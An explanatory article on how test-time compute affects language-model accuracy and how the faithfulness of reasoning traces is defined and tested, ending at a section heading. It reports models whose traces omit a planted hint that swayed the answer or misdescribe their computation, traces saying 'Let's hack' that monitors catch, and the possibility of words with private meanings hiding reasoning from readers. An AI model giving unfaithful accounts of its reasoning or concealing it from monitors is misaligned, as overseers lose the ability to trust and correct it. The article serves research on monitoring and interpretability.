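# How test-time compute affects the accuracy of language models and the faithfulness of their reasoning traces

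## Test-time compute, reasoning traces and faithfulness

Test-time compute is the computation a language model uses to answer a question, rather than during training. A model can use more of it by reasoning for longer, answering the same question many times, or checking and revising what it has written, and its answers often improve as a result. Most of this extra computation produces text, called a reasoning trace. The trace reads like a person working through a problem, and people use it to find out why the model answered as it did. Faithfulness is the degree to which the trace accurately describes the process that produced the answer.

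### How a model writes an answer

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text. It then runs the model on the longer text to get the next token, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

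Drawing the token is known as sampling, and a setting, the temperature, controls how random it is. If token i has score s_i and the temperature is T, the token's probability is

p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

Suppose a model has written "5 + 12 + 13 =" and is choosing between two tokens, "30" with a score of 2 and "32" with a score of 1. At a temperature (T) of 1, it writes "30" 73% of the time, compared with 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of "30" approaches 100%. At ordinary temperatures, the same question can therefore get different answers on different runs, and several methods that use more compute depend on this variation.

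A model can answer straight away or first write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, which is all the text before the final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. In a typical trace, the model notes that the third side is missing, uses Pythagoras's theorem to get 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

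Most language models will produce a trace like this if the prompt tells them to think step by step. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, do so unprompted because developers usually use reinforcement learning to train them to write a long trace before answering. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a model can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on one problem, and customers can adjust the amount with an effort setting.

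Training also affects the two kinds of trace differently. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a prompted model's trace is ordinary output, under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its writing. When developers train a reasoning model, they mostly reward the final answer and don't reward or penalise the trace directly, so training shapes the trace only through its contribution to rewarded answers. The trace may therefore contain things that training would have penalised in an answer, including an intent to misbehave. This argument holds only to the extent that developers don't train the trace directly, and Korbak and colleagues list several ways they might, such as rewarding traces that are shorter or look acceptable.

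### Ways to spend more compute on one question

Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, separate test-time scaling, which spends more computation on an answer and typically leaves the model as it was, from test-time learning, which alters the model's state using information it meets in deployment. Test-time compute usually refers to scaling. Its main forms look like this on the triangle problem (the runs and slips are invented):

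- A longer trace. The model writes more steps before it answers. Having reached 30 cm, it might go on to confirm that 13 × 13 = 169.
- Many traces and a vote. The model answers five times from scratch and ends with 30, 30, 17, 30 and 32. The most common answer, 30, becomes the final one. Researchers call this self-consistency.
- Many traces and a verifier. A verifier is anything that scores or accepts answers: a test suite, a proof checker, a trained reward model. Here a few lines of code could square the third side in each trace and compare the result with 25 + 144. The code would find the right trace even if only one of the five had it.
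- Revision. The model writes 17, criticises its own answer (a perimeter needs three sides), and writes 30. This loop is self-refinement. If no outside information about whether the answer is right enters the loop, it is intrinsic self-correction.
- Latent reasoning. The model does the extra work in its internal states, the arrays of numbers it computes on the way to each token, and prints only "30".

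A verifier can only pick a right answer if the model has produced one. Coverage, or pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k samples is right. If each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that solves a problem 30% of the time has 83% coverage with five samples. A vote over the same five samples could easily fail, since a wrong answer may be more common than the right one.

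Niu and colleagues group verifiers with retrieval and tool use as external resources, and they classify longer reasoning and voting as plain inference-time computation. The distinction is useful because a proof checker adds information that the model does not have, while a vote only combines answers the model already produces. In practice, a system can use several forms of test-time compute together by sampling a reasoning model many times, and each long trace may also contain revisions.

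### What faithfulness means

The idea of faithfulness is older than reasoning models. Jacovi and Goldberg wrote *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) when heat maps over the input words were a popular way to explain a language system. They call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

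Nobody can measure how faithful an explanation is by judging its quality. A reader who already understood the model's process would not need an explanation, and any other reader can only judge whether it is plausible. Knowing the correct answer doesn't help either, because an explanation of a wrong answer can be just as faithful as an explanation of a right one. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heat-maps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the nicer-looking heat-maps go with correct answers, but none of the heat-maps would show what drove the model.

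They also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation approximates the process it describes, so it loses information, and a determined critic will always find an input where the two differ. They propose asking how faithful explanations are for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

Barez and colleagues split faithfulness into four conditions. The steps must be causally relevant, so that replacing one with its negation would change the answer. The answer must depend on the written reasoning and not on some other factor. The trace must be complete, including every critical cause, and it should be sound, meaning that its reasoning follows norms such as logic. Soundness fits poorly with the other three, as they partly concede, because a model can reason badly, and an accurate account of bad reasoning will contain bad steps. It seems cleaner to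 treat soundness as a kind of correctness.

Researchers often assume that a reasoning trace is a true account of the model's computation. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on this assumption. In medical AI, 14 of 35 papers did. The overall figure is an estimate because GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts, but the researchers also checked the medical papers manually.

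### Properties that faithfulness is easily confused with

Faithfulness is whether a model's account of how it reached an answer is accurate, so a correct answer can come with an unfaithful account. Barez and colleagues relay an example from Lindsey and colleagues, who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation on sums like 36 + 59. The model combined features that work like a lookup table ("something near 36 plus something near 60") with features that calculate. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. The answer was right, but the model had not used the method it described. It gave this account afterwards, on request, so the account was not a reasoning trace, but a similar mismatch can occur within one. A trace might compute the triangle's third side as 16, then add "the hypotenuse length of 13" a line later and finish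 with 30. A reader who followed the written steps would get 33.

The opposite case is a wrong answer with a faithful trace. Suppose the model writes that 25 + 144 = 159, takes the square root (about 12.6) and answers 29.6 cm. If that error really produced the answer, the trace accurately records the mistake, and a reader can see which line to fix.

Models can produce plausible but unfaithful traces even when the prompt isn't designed to mislead them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". Some models systematically answered yes to both or no to both, with a coherent-looking argument each time. The researchers found preliminary evidence that a bias towards yes or no drove these answers, but a reader would not suspect this from the arguments. The rates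 of such unfaithfulness were as high as 13% for production models, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched on. Conversely, a bare string like "25 144 169 13 30" would convince few readers but might still be a faithful trace, containing all the working the model used.

Completeness is a matter of degree. The sides 5, 12 and 13 appear together in many textbooks, so a model may both recall the third side and calculate it, but write down only the calculation. Every written step contributed to the answer, but the trace omits the recall. Barez and colleagues consider such gaps tolerable as long as the trace contains the critical causes. They contrast this with a prompt that contains a planted false line, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". If the model copies 32 into its last step and never mentions the planted line, the trace omits what decided the answer.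 Mentioning such a factor is called disclosure, and many tests of faithfulness count how often models do it.

Monitorability is how well a reader of a model's output can predict a given property of its behaviour, such as whether it is cheating on a coding task. Korbak and colleagues cite traces in which misbehaving models wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage". One such line is enough for a monitor, even if the rest of the trace leaves out a great deal. Conversely, a model could conceivably use ordinary words with private meanings, so that the trace contained the whole computation but no reader could use it.

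The distinction between these properties matters when deciding how to use traces. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from a Canadian AI institute, reviews experiments on unfaithful traces and concludes that people should not use traces to ensure safety, or even rely on them for debugging. Korbak and colleagues cite the same experiments but still recommend reading traces as one imperfect layer of safety among several. The experiments are strong evidence against treating a trace as a full explanation, or a clean-looking trace as a sign that nothing is wrong. They are much weaker evidence against using traces to catch the problems that do appear in them, so Amii's conclusion seems too strong.

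### Why a trace can carry the computation and still leave things out

There is some reason to expect a reasoning trace to be faithful, because every token the model writes becomes input for the tokens after it. Once "169" is in the text, the model can use it to work out the square root. Korbak and colleagues compare this to working memory, based on how the models are built. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which are stacks of layers in which information moves only upwards while the model computes a token. A result from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only as a written token. This limits how many steps that each depend on the one before can fit into the computation of one token, so a long enough chain of them has to pass through the text.

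A model may not use its reasoning trace when it can answer without it. Let q be the question, r the trace and a the answer. The model produces the answer with probability P(a | q, r), which can depend on q directly. If that probability stays the same whatever r contains, the trace contributed nothing, and the answer came only from the question or a hint in it.

*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of chain of thought (CoT), which it calls CoT-as-computation and CoT-as-rationalisation. In CoT-as-rationalisation, the model's answer is determined before it writes the reasoning, even though the reasoning appears first in the output. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports that this happens frequently.

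How much a model relies on its reasoning trace seems to depend heavily on the difficulty of the problem. A large model can probably work out without a trace that a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm has a perimeter of 30 cm, so any trace it writes may not affect the answer. With legs of 4,871 and 9,263 cm, it has much more need to write down the intermediate numbers. Li and colleagues inserted flawed steps into the traces of Qwen 3-4B, a small reasoning model, while it judged whether requests for music playlists were safe. The model's internal state soon recovered in "easy" cases, but the disturbance lasted for several steps in "hard" ones. However, they had defined "hard" cases as those where inserted errors damaged the model's performance, so the result mostly confirms that the model's internal states and outputs change together.

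Korbak and colleagues make a related distinction between necessity and propensity. A model cannot do some tasks without writing out its reasoning, while on others it only tends to write it out. They put more trust in necessity, but even there they claim only that some of the relevant reasoning must appear in the trace. A trace can therefore carry the computation without being faithful, for example by including the working for a hard sum but omitting the hint that swayed the final choice. A trace written after the answer was settled can also correctly describe how the model settled it.

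### Raw traces and summaries

All of this concerns the raw trace, the tokens that the model wrote and read back. Outsiders never see this trace for many of the most widely used models. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, states that any reasoning text customers receive is a summary written by a different model. On newer Claude models, even the summary stays hidden unless the customer asks for it. OpenAI also withholds raw reasoning tokens from its API but offers optional summaries, and Google returns "thought summaries" for Gemini. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* records that the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return summaries.

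Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the main exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how companies hosting its open-weight gpt-oss models can pass on the raw trace, and says that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer this for now.

Summaries of a model's reasoning make it hard to judge whether the model disclosed a hint. If the summary a customer sees doesn't mention the hint, the model may never have mentioned it, or the summarising model may have left it out. Anthropic describes its summaries as preserving the key ideas, and half a sentence about a hint may not count as one. Experiments that alter a reasoning step and check whether the answer changes are also hard to run, because Anthropic encrypts the full reasoning and requires customers to send it back unmodified. OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens behind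 each response, so outsiders can plot a closed model's accuracy against the amount of reasoning it did, but only the developer can directly test whether that reasoning is faithful.

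## How faithfulness is tested

Researchers cannot directly compare a trace with the process that produced the model's answer, so most tests of faithfulness change something, usually the trace or the prompt, and record whether the answer or the trace changes as well. Each test detects only some of the ways a trace can be unfaithful, so a trace that passes one test can fail another.

### Altering the trace

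*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed four tests in which researchers edit a model's trace and then ask the model for its answer again. One of the questions comes from AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. In an imaginary population, 30% of people own a television, and 24% of those owners have four or more. What share of the whole population has four or more? In its trace, the model restated the two percentages, multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and correctly chose 7.2% from five options.

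In **early answering**, the researchers cut the trace short and asked the model for an answer. They started with no trace, then gave it the first sentence, then the first two, and so on. The written reasoning made no difference to the answer if the model picks (D) with no trace at all, but it did if the model picks (E) until the multiplication appears and (D) from then on.

To score a whole set of questions, the researchers plotted how often the shortened trace led to the original answer against the fraction of the trace the model had seen. The score is the area over this curve:

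AOC = Σ_n w_n ∫₀¹ (1 − m_n(x)) dx

Here m_n(x) is the share of matching answers when the model is given a fraction x of an n-sentence trace, and w_n is the share of traces with n sentences. A score of 0 means cutting the trace never changed an answer. Higher scores mean the answers depended more on the text.

**Inserted mistakes** are a similar test. A second model rewrites one sentence of the trace to include an error, and the original model continues from there. In the television question, the error changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which is not one of the options, and chose (C). Since the answer changed, the model was evidently using its trace. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. Lanham and colleagues estimate that at least 80% of the rewritten sentences contained a plausible mistake, so up to 20% may not have. A model might also notice the error and correct it,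 and the test would then wrongly count it as ignoring its trace. This is probably a bigger problem with reasoning models, which often recheck their own work.

**Paraphrasing** tests for hidden codes, such as useful information stored in a trace's punctuation or word choice. The researchers reworded the beginning of each trace and let the model write the rest. Accuracy stayed about the same, whereas a drop would have meant that the exact wording carried information beyond its ordinary meaning.

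**Filler text** replaces the whole trace with rows of dots to test whether the extra computation that comes with more tokens improves accuracy by itself. If it does, the model could also be doing useful work during a normal trace without writing it down. Lanham and colleagues found that the dots did not improve accuracy on any of their eight tasks and slightly reduced it on some.

They ran these tests on a model with 175 billion parameters, tuned to be a helpful assistant, and sampled 100 traces for each question. The traces averaged only four sentences, far shorter than those of current reasoning models. The results of the first two tests varied widely between tasks:

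| Task | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Early answering score | Inserted mistakes score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
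| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the bottom three tasks. Lanham and colleagues don't claim that a high score proves a trace faithful. Each of their four tests can help rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, but a trace could pass them all and still omit something important.

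### Whether the trace was needed

The main problem with early answering is that it measures whether the model needed its trace. Someone who knows that 7 × 8 = 56 can write out an accurate explanation, but covering it up won't change their answer, so the explanation would count as unfaithful under this test.

On ARC-Easy, the model got 96% of the questions right both with and without a trace. Two answers to the same question can differ only if at least one is wrong, so removing the whole trace could change at most about 8% of the answers (4% + 4%). Even if every trace had been a perfect account of the model's reasoning, the score would have been close to zero. On AQuA, the model was wrong 72% of the time without a trace, so removing the trace could change many more answers.

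The same pattern holds across the table. The more accurate the model is on a task without a trace, the lower the task's early answering score, except on TruthfulQA. Lanham and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that the model may rely more on its trace when it cannot do the task without one. They also found that larger, more capable models usually scored as less faithful, as did models doing easier versions of addition tasks. Both results could mean that the traces were less accurate, or only that they were less necessary.

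A model's answers can depend on its reasoning trace without becoming much more accurate. On LogiQA, the trace raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the task had the second-highest early answering score. The trace changed the model's answers, but about as often for the worse as for the better.

A high score is therefore good evidence that the answer depends on the trace, one of Barez and colleagues' conditions for faithfulness. A low score is ambiguous because the trace may be unrelated to how the model reached its answer, or it may accurately record a calculation that the model could also do without writing it out. A low score is still some reason for caution, since a trace that doesn't affect the answer could contain almost anything.

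### Adding a hint to the prompt

The hint test leaves the trace alone and changes the prompt. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced it in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), where they argued that traces are systematically unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe a typical version:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
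2. Choose one of the other options at random and add a hint that points to it.
3. Ask again, and keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the new trace discloses the hint as a reason for the answer.

The score is the share of these switched answers whose traces disclose the hint. For the television question, the prompt might now begin with the claim that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B). Suppose the model switches from (D) to (B) and writes that 24% of television owners have four or more sets, so the answer is 24%. This trace fails because it never mentions the professor.

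When a trace fails the test, the researchers know that it leaves out a cause of the answer, because they added the hint themselves and saw the answer change. (Some answers would change by chance if the model sampled its tokens at random, so Zaman and Srivastava always took the most probable token in this experiment.) A pass is much less informative because it shows only that the trace mentions one factor the researchers chose, and the rest of the trace could still be wrong.

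The test also excludes questions on which the hint had no effect. In Zaman and Srivastava's experiments, the professor's opinion changed 1,427 of 2,376 ARC-Easy answers from one small model, Gemma 3 4B, but only 161 from another, Llama 3.2 3B. The disclosure rate therefore does not measure how easily hints sway a model.

Deciding whether a trace discloses a hint also takes some judgement, because a model might mention the professor only to disagree, or repeat the hint without relying on it. Researchers usually ask another language model to decide. Zaman and Srivastava checked their judge, gpt-oss-20b, against their own labels on 100 traces and found that it agreed with them 80% of the time. But it flagged only 31% of the traces they had labelled as disclosures, and only 36% of the traces it flagged had that label. These figures imply that the humans found about 16 disclosures and the judge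 about 14, so the judge's overall rate was close to theirs, but its verdict on any single trace was unreliable.

### How the verdicts can differ

The three tests can give opposite verdicts on the television question. In this table, the traces and the model's reactions are invented, and "faithful" is only what the test would conclude:

| Trace | Early answering | Inserted mistake | Hint test |
|---|---|---|---|
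| With the hint in the prompt, the model argues for 24% and never mentions the professor. Without this argument it would have picked (E). | Answer changes: faithful | Answer changes: faithful | No disclosure: unfaithful |
| With the hint in the prompt, the model writes that it trusts the professor and picks (B). | Answer stays the same: unfaithful | Answer stays the same: unfaithful | Disclosure: faithful |
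| With no hint, the model calculates 7.2% correctly, but it would have picked (D) anyway. | Answer stays the same: unfaithful | Answer stays the same: unfaithful | Does not apply |

The candid trace in the middle row fails early answering because the hint stays in the prompt when the trace is removed, so the model can still follow it. The argument in the top row does lead the model to (B), but it leaves out why the model started arguing for (B). Both tests are working as intended, because early answering and inserted mistakes check whether the text affects the answer, while the hint test checks whether the text mentions a particular influence.

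Zaman and Srivastava found the same kind of disagreement in real models. They tested Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B on questions from OpenBookQA, StrategyQA and ARC-Easy. The hints were the professor's opinion, metadata in the prompt that gave an answer, and black squares that marked the correct option in the worked examples and the suggested option in the question. For every combination of model, dataset and hint, the hint test classed roughly 80% or more of the switched answers as unfaithful. With the metadata and black squares, it classed nearly all of them as unfaithful.

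They then gave the failed traces two more tests. One was a version of the filler test that differs from Lanham and colleagues' original. They replaced the trace with a single "..." and counted the trace as faithful if the answer changed, which is nearly the same as early answering with no sentences left.

*Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek et al., 2025) introduced the other method, unlearning, which changes the model itself. Suppose one step of a trace is "copper conducts electricity." The researchers train the model until it assigns that sentence a much lower probability, then ask the question again without any trace. If the answer changes, the model was probably using what the step described. They repeat this for each step, starting from the original model every time, and class the trace as faithful if unlearning even one step changes the answer.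 They also tested the model on unrelated questions to check that the training hadn't damaged it more generally, and found that its other abilities stayed largely intact.

Many of the failed traces passed one of these tests, but the rates varied a great deal:

- **Filler.** More than 20% passed in many settings. The highest rate among the small models was about 60%, for Llama 3.2 3B with black squares on ARC-Easy. None of Gemma's 83 failed traces passed on StrategyQA with the professor hint.
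- **Unlearning.** At least half of the traces that the researchers could test passed for Llama 3.2 3B in every setting. Gemma's rate was usually much lower.

Zaman and Srivastava repeated part of the study with a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B and with Qwen 3 32B, a reasoning model. The hint test still classed most traces as unfaithful, although the rate fell to about 65% for Qwen on OpenBookQA with the professor hint. When black squares were the hint on the same questions, 47 of the 65 Qwen traces that failed the hint test passed the filler test. When metadata was the hint, only one of the 659 Llama traces that failed the hint test passed the filler test.

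These results show that the tests disagree, but they are weaker evidence that the failed traces were faithful. The unlearning test can only run when the model gives the same answer with and without its trace, and these are largely the traces that fail the filler test. A trace passes the filler test if removing it changes the answer. If the answer stays the same, the trace can still pass the unlearning test, where one successful step is enough. It would be surprising if many traces failed both.

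### Tracing the influence of a hint

Causal mediation analysis measures how much a hint affects the answer directly from the prompt and how much it affects the answer indirectly, by changing the trace. Zaman and Srivastava separate these two effects by mixing prompts and traces from different runs.

Let x be the original question and c its trace, and let x_h and c_h be the versions with the hint. If p_h is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, the average effects are:

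Direct effect = E[p_h(x_h, c) − p_h(x, c)]

Indirect effect = E[p_h(x, c_h) − p_h(x, c)]

For the television question, suppose the model gives (B) a probability of 5% with the original prompt and trace. Adding the hint about the professor to the prompt but keeping the original trace raises this to 25%, so the direct effect is 20 percentage points. Using the original prompt with the trace that the hint produced raises it from 5% to 60%, so the indirect effect is 55 points. In this made-up example, most of the hint's influence would pass through the written argument, even though it doesn't mention the professor.

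Zaman and Srivastava ran this analysis on traces that did not disclose the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was significantly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. It was larger than the direct effect in some cases, such as Llama 3 8B on StrategyQA and OpenBookQA, and smaller in others. The direct effect was generally larger when the metadata gave the answer away, and the indirect effect was larger with the black squares. One exception was Qwen 3 32B, whose traces made the hinted answer less likely with the metadata hint.

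Many of these traces, therefore, were not just written to justify an answer the model had already settled on. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. They argue that a model's computation is spread over many components and that a short text can't describe all of it. They also point out that sampling more traces often produces one that mentions the professor, though this works much less well for the other two hints.

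But a hint that changes the answer is not a minor detail. Someone who reads the argument for 24% will think the model misunderstood the question and may try rewording it, when the right fix is to delete the professor's opinion. Sun (2026) observes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that unfaithful explanations can mislead people about why a model made a decision and hide the ways it fails. This happens whether we call the omission unfaithful or incomplete. Barez and colleagues would call it unfaithful, because their definition requires a trace to include every critical cause.

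The mediation result may even make the omission more worrying. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, the trace produced with a hint treats an "electrical path" as a physical path that must be kept clear. The hint seems to have steered the reasoning towards the suggested answer, but a reader would see a strange argument and no mention of the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that a trace's failure to mention a hint does not prove that the whole trace is disconnected from the model's computation. But their broader claim, that reports of widespread unfaithfulness mostly come from over-interpreting the hint test, seems too strong. The test measures whether a trace discloses the hint, and an explanation that omits the deciding factor is seriously flawed even if the rest of it is accurate.

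### Predicting behaviour from an explanation

Simulatability is a more practical standard. An explanation that shows how a model makes decisions should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a score in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that tests based on hints and reasoning errors will become less useful as models improve, because capable models will make fewer of the mistakes those tests look for.

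Their test involves two models. A reference model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A predictor model then sees the question, the answer and a second patient who differs in one or two respects, and guesses how the reference model will classify the second patient. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the normalized simulatability gain:

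NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 30%. A score of 100% means the predictor is always right when it has the explanations, and a negative score means the explanations make its predictions less accurate.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most of the cases were real records from medical, employment and financial datasets, and the rest were moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Using existing records avoided the unnatural questions that researchers sometimes create by inserting random words. Every model's explanations improved predictions, with an NSG between 11% and 37% when averaged over five predictors.

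An explanation could help a predictor without describing the model's process, for example by giving reasons that apply to most similar cases. To check for this, Mayne and colleagues also gave the predictors explanations from different models that had reached the same answer. These helped less than the model's own explanations, even when the other model was stronger. Models therefore seem to have some information about their own decisions that other models don't.

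About 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

These results mainly concern explanations written for users, although Mayne and colleagues report the same conclusions for reasoning traces. The score also depends on which cases the predictor has to guess. An accurate trace for the television question would raise the score very little, because a competent predictor can do the multiplication without it. And if the hint is the same in all the similar cases, an explanation that leaves it out can still score well. Simulatability and the hint test therefore measure different things, and a model could do well on only one of them.

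### Benchmarks that label individual traces

Most of these scores are averages over many traces, but a person using a model wants to know whether the trace they are reading is faithful. Several recent benchmarks label individual traces for faithfulness, so researchers can check their tests against the labels. The reliability of these checks depends on where the labels came from.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected over 1,000 traces from four models on questions about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. Two experts labelled the traces in three rounds. They first worked separately, then discussed uncertain cases and disagreements, and finally checked each other's labels and discarded cases they could not settle. Their final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.81 to 0.97, but this is less impressive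 than it looks because they had already discussed their disagreements.

The experts could not see the models' internal processes, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, so they looked for signs in the traces that the reasoning justified an answer chosen in advance, or that the steps contained gaps, contradictions or irrelevant material. The most common sign was a skipped step. These signs are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but a faithful record of bad reasoning would show some of them too. The experts labelled 52% of traces with wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 23% of those with right answers. Models may be less faithful when they are wrong, but the experts may also have been partly judging the quality of the reasoning rather than its faithfulness.

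The older tests matched these labels poorly. Shen and colleagues measured the match with F1, which combines the proportion of flagged traces that are truly unfaithful with the proportion of unfaithful traces that the test catches. Across 16 combinations of model and dataset, early answering had F1 scores between 11 and 63 out of 100, and in three of them it did worse than random guessing. Inserting mistakes scored between 15 and 67. Asking a strong language model to read the trace usually worked best, with scores between 42 and 79, which is unsurprising because the model saw the same text as the experts. Given how the experts made the labels, early answering could match them poorly and still be a good test of whether an answer depends on its trace.

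Other researchers have tried to use evidence from inside the model. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for this. It proves that if a faithful and an unfaithful process would respond identically to every edit, no test based only on those responses can tell them apart.

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes one detector of this kind. The detector maps which internal features of Llama 3.1 8B contributed to important words in each sentence, builds one graph from these maps and another from the written sentences, and measures the distance between the two graphs. It classified 78% of traces correctly on the questions about misconceptions and 69% on the logic questions. But the researchers trained it to make the distance small for traces the experts had labelled faithful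 and large for the others, so its standard of faithfulness still comes from people reading the text, even though it uses the model's internal computation.

In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a similar detector on the FaithCoT-Bench labels and on a second benchmark, BonaFide. They fed finished traces from many different models into Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 4B, translated that model's internal states into words at different layers and stages of the trace, and trained a simple classifier on the results. Its balanced accuracy averaged about 74%, compared with roughly 65% for the best alternatives and 50% for guessing. Because the detector used the internal states of Llama or Qwen rather than those of the model that wrote the trace, patterns in the text could explain much of its success, and it is hard to see how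 it could reveal what went on inside the original model.

BonaFide's labels have a firmer basis than the experts' impressions. In the part that Wang and colleagues used, each question comes with a misleading hint, and the benchmark keeps only traces whose final answer follows it. Planting the hint gives much better evidence of what influenced the answer than reading the trace alone does. A trace is labeled faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint, and unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint or credits an invented source. The 1,016 traces come from ten models, and 87.5% are labeled unfaithful. This is the hint test again, so the labels show only whether a trace disclosed one known influence, not whether its other steps were accurate.

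Detectors can also be unstable. Mohammad and colleagues tested six types of detector on 14,996 traces, including pairs that differed only in ways that should not affect faithfulness, such as paraphrasing. The verdicts often changed, and over 80% of this instability came from the random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices) rather than the changes to the traces. This result needs independent confirmation, partly because the same paper reports Lanham and colleagues' finding on model size backwards. If it is confirmed, a single run of a detector is poor evidence about any particular trace. Combining the verdicts from four seeds made ordinary detectors almost as stable as the one Mohammad and colleagues had designed to be stable.

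## How longer reasoning changes accuracy

The most direct way to use more test-time compute is to let a model write a longer trace before it answers. This usually raises accuracy, but the gains shrink as the trace grows, and on some tasks accuracy eventually falls. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against using a single "budget" number to compare longer traces with sampling or search, because these methods differ in how they use compute and how they fail.

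### Why a longer trace can help

When computing one token, a transformer can perform only a limited number of steps that each depend on the last, roughly one per layer. If it writes a result down, it can start the next computation from that result, so a model with L layers can chain together at most roughly n × L steps over n tokens.

To find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 4,871 and 9,263 cm, a model can square both legs at the same time, but it needs both squares before it can add them and the sum before it can take the root. Squaring a four-digit number also involves carries that depend on earlier digits. A model that answers immediately has to do all of this within its layers. With a trace, the model can do a little of the work at each token. It can write the squares, 23,726,641 and 85,803,169, add them to get 109,529,810, and work out a root of about 10,465.65 and a perimeter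 of about 24,599.65 cm.

The n × L figure is only an upper limit, and a model may use its extra steps badly or not at all. Unless the model uses latent reasoning, it also has to write its intermediate results in its tokens, which may be why rows of dots did not improve accuracy in Lanham and colleagues' tests.

If this argument is right, longer reasoning should help most when a question requires several steps and least when it requires a fact the model never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compared models with thinking on and off, using SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, and FRAMES, which asks questions that combine several facts. For the GPT-5 models, "off" was a minimal setting that used no reasoning tokens.

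| Model | SimpleQA, off | SimpleQA, on | FRAMES, off | FRAMES, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 14.6% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 22.0% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 16.9% | 32.8% |

All three models gained more on FRAMES, as the argument predicts, but they also improved on SimpleQA. Some of the SimpleQA improvement may come from guessing more often. Gemini's hallucination rate there rose from 29% to 48%, so it gave more wrong answers as well as more right ones. More guessing can't explain GPT-5's improvement, because its hallucination rate fell from 25% to 15%. Thinking may help a model recall facts it has only partly learned. According to the paper, though, reasoning for even longer once thinking is on was not yet an effective way to improve answers like these.

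### How training produces long traces

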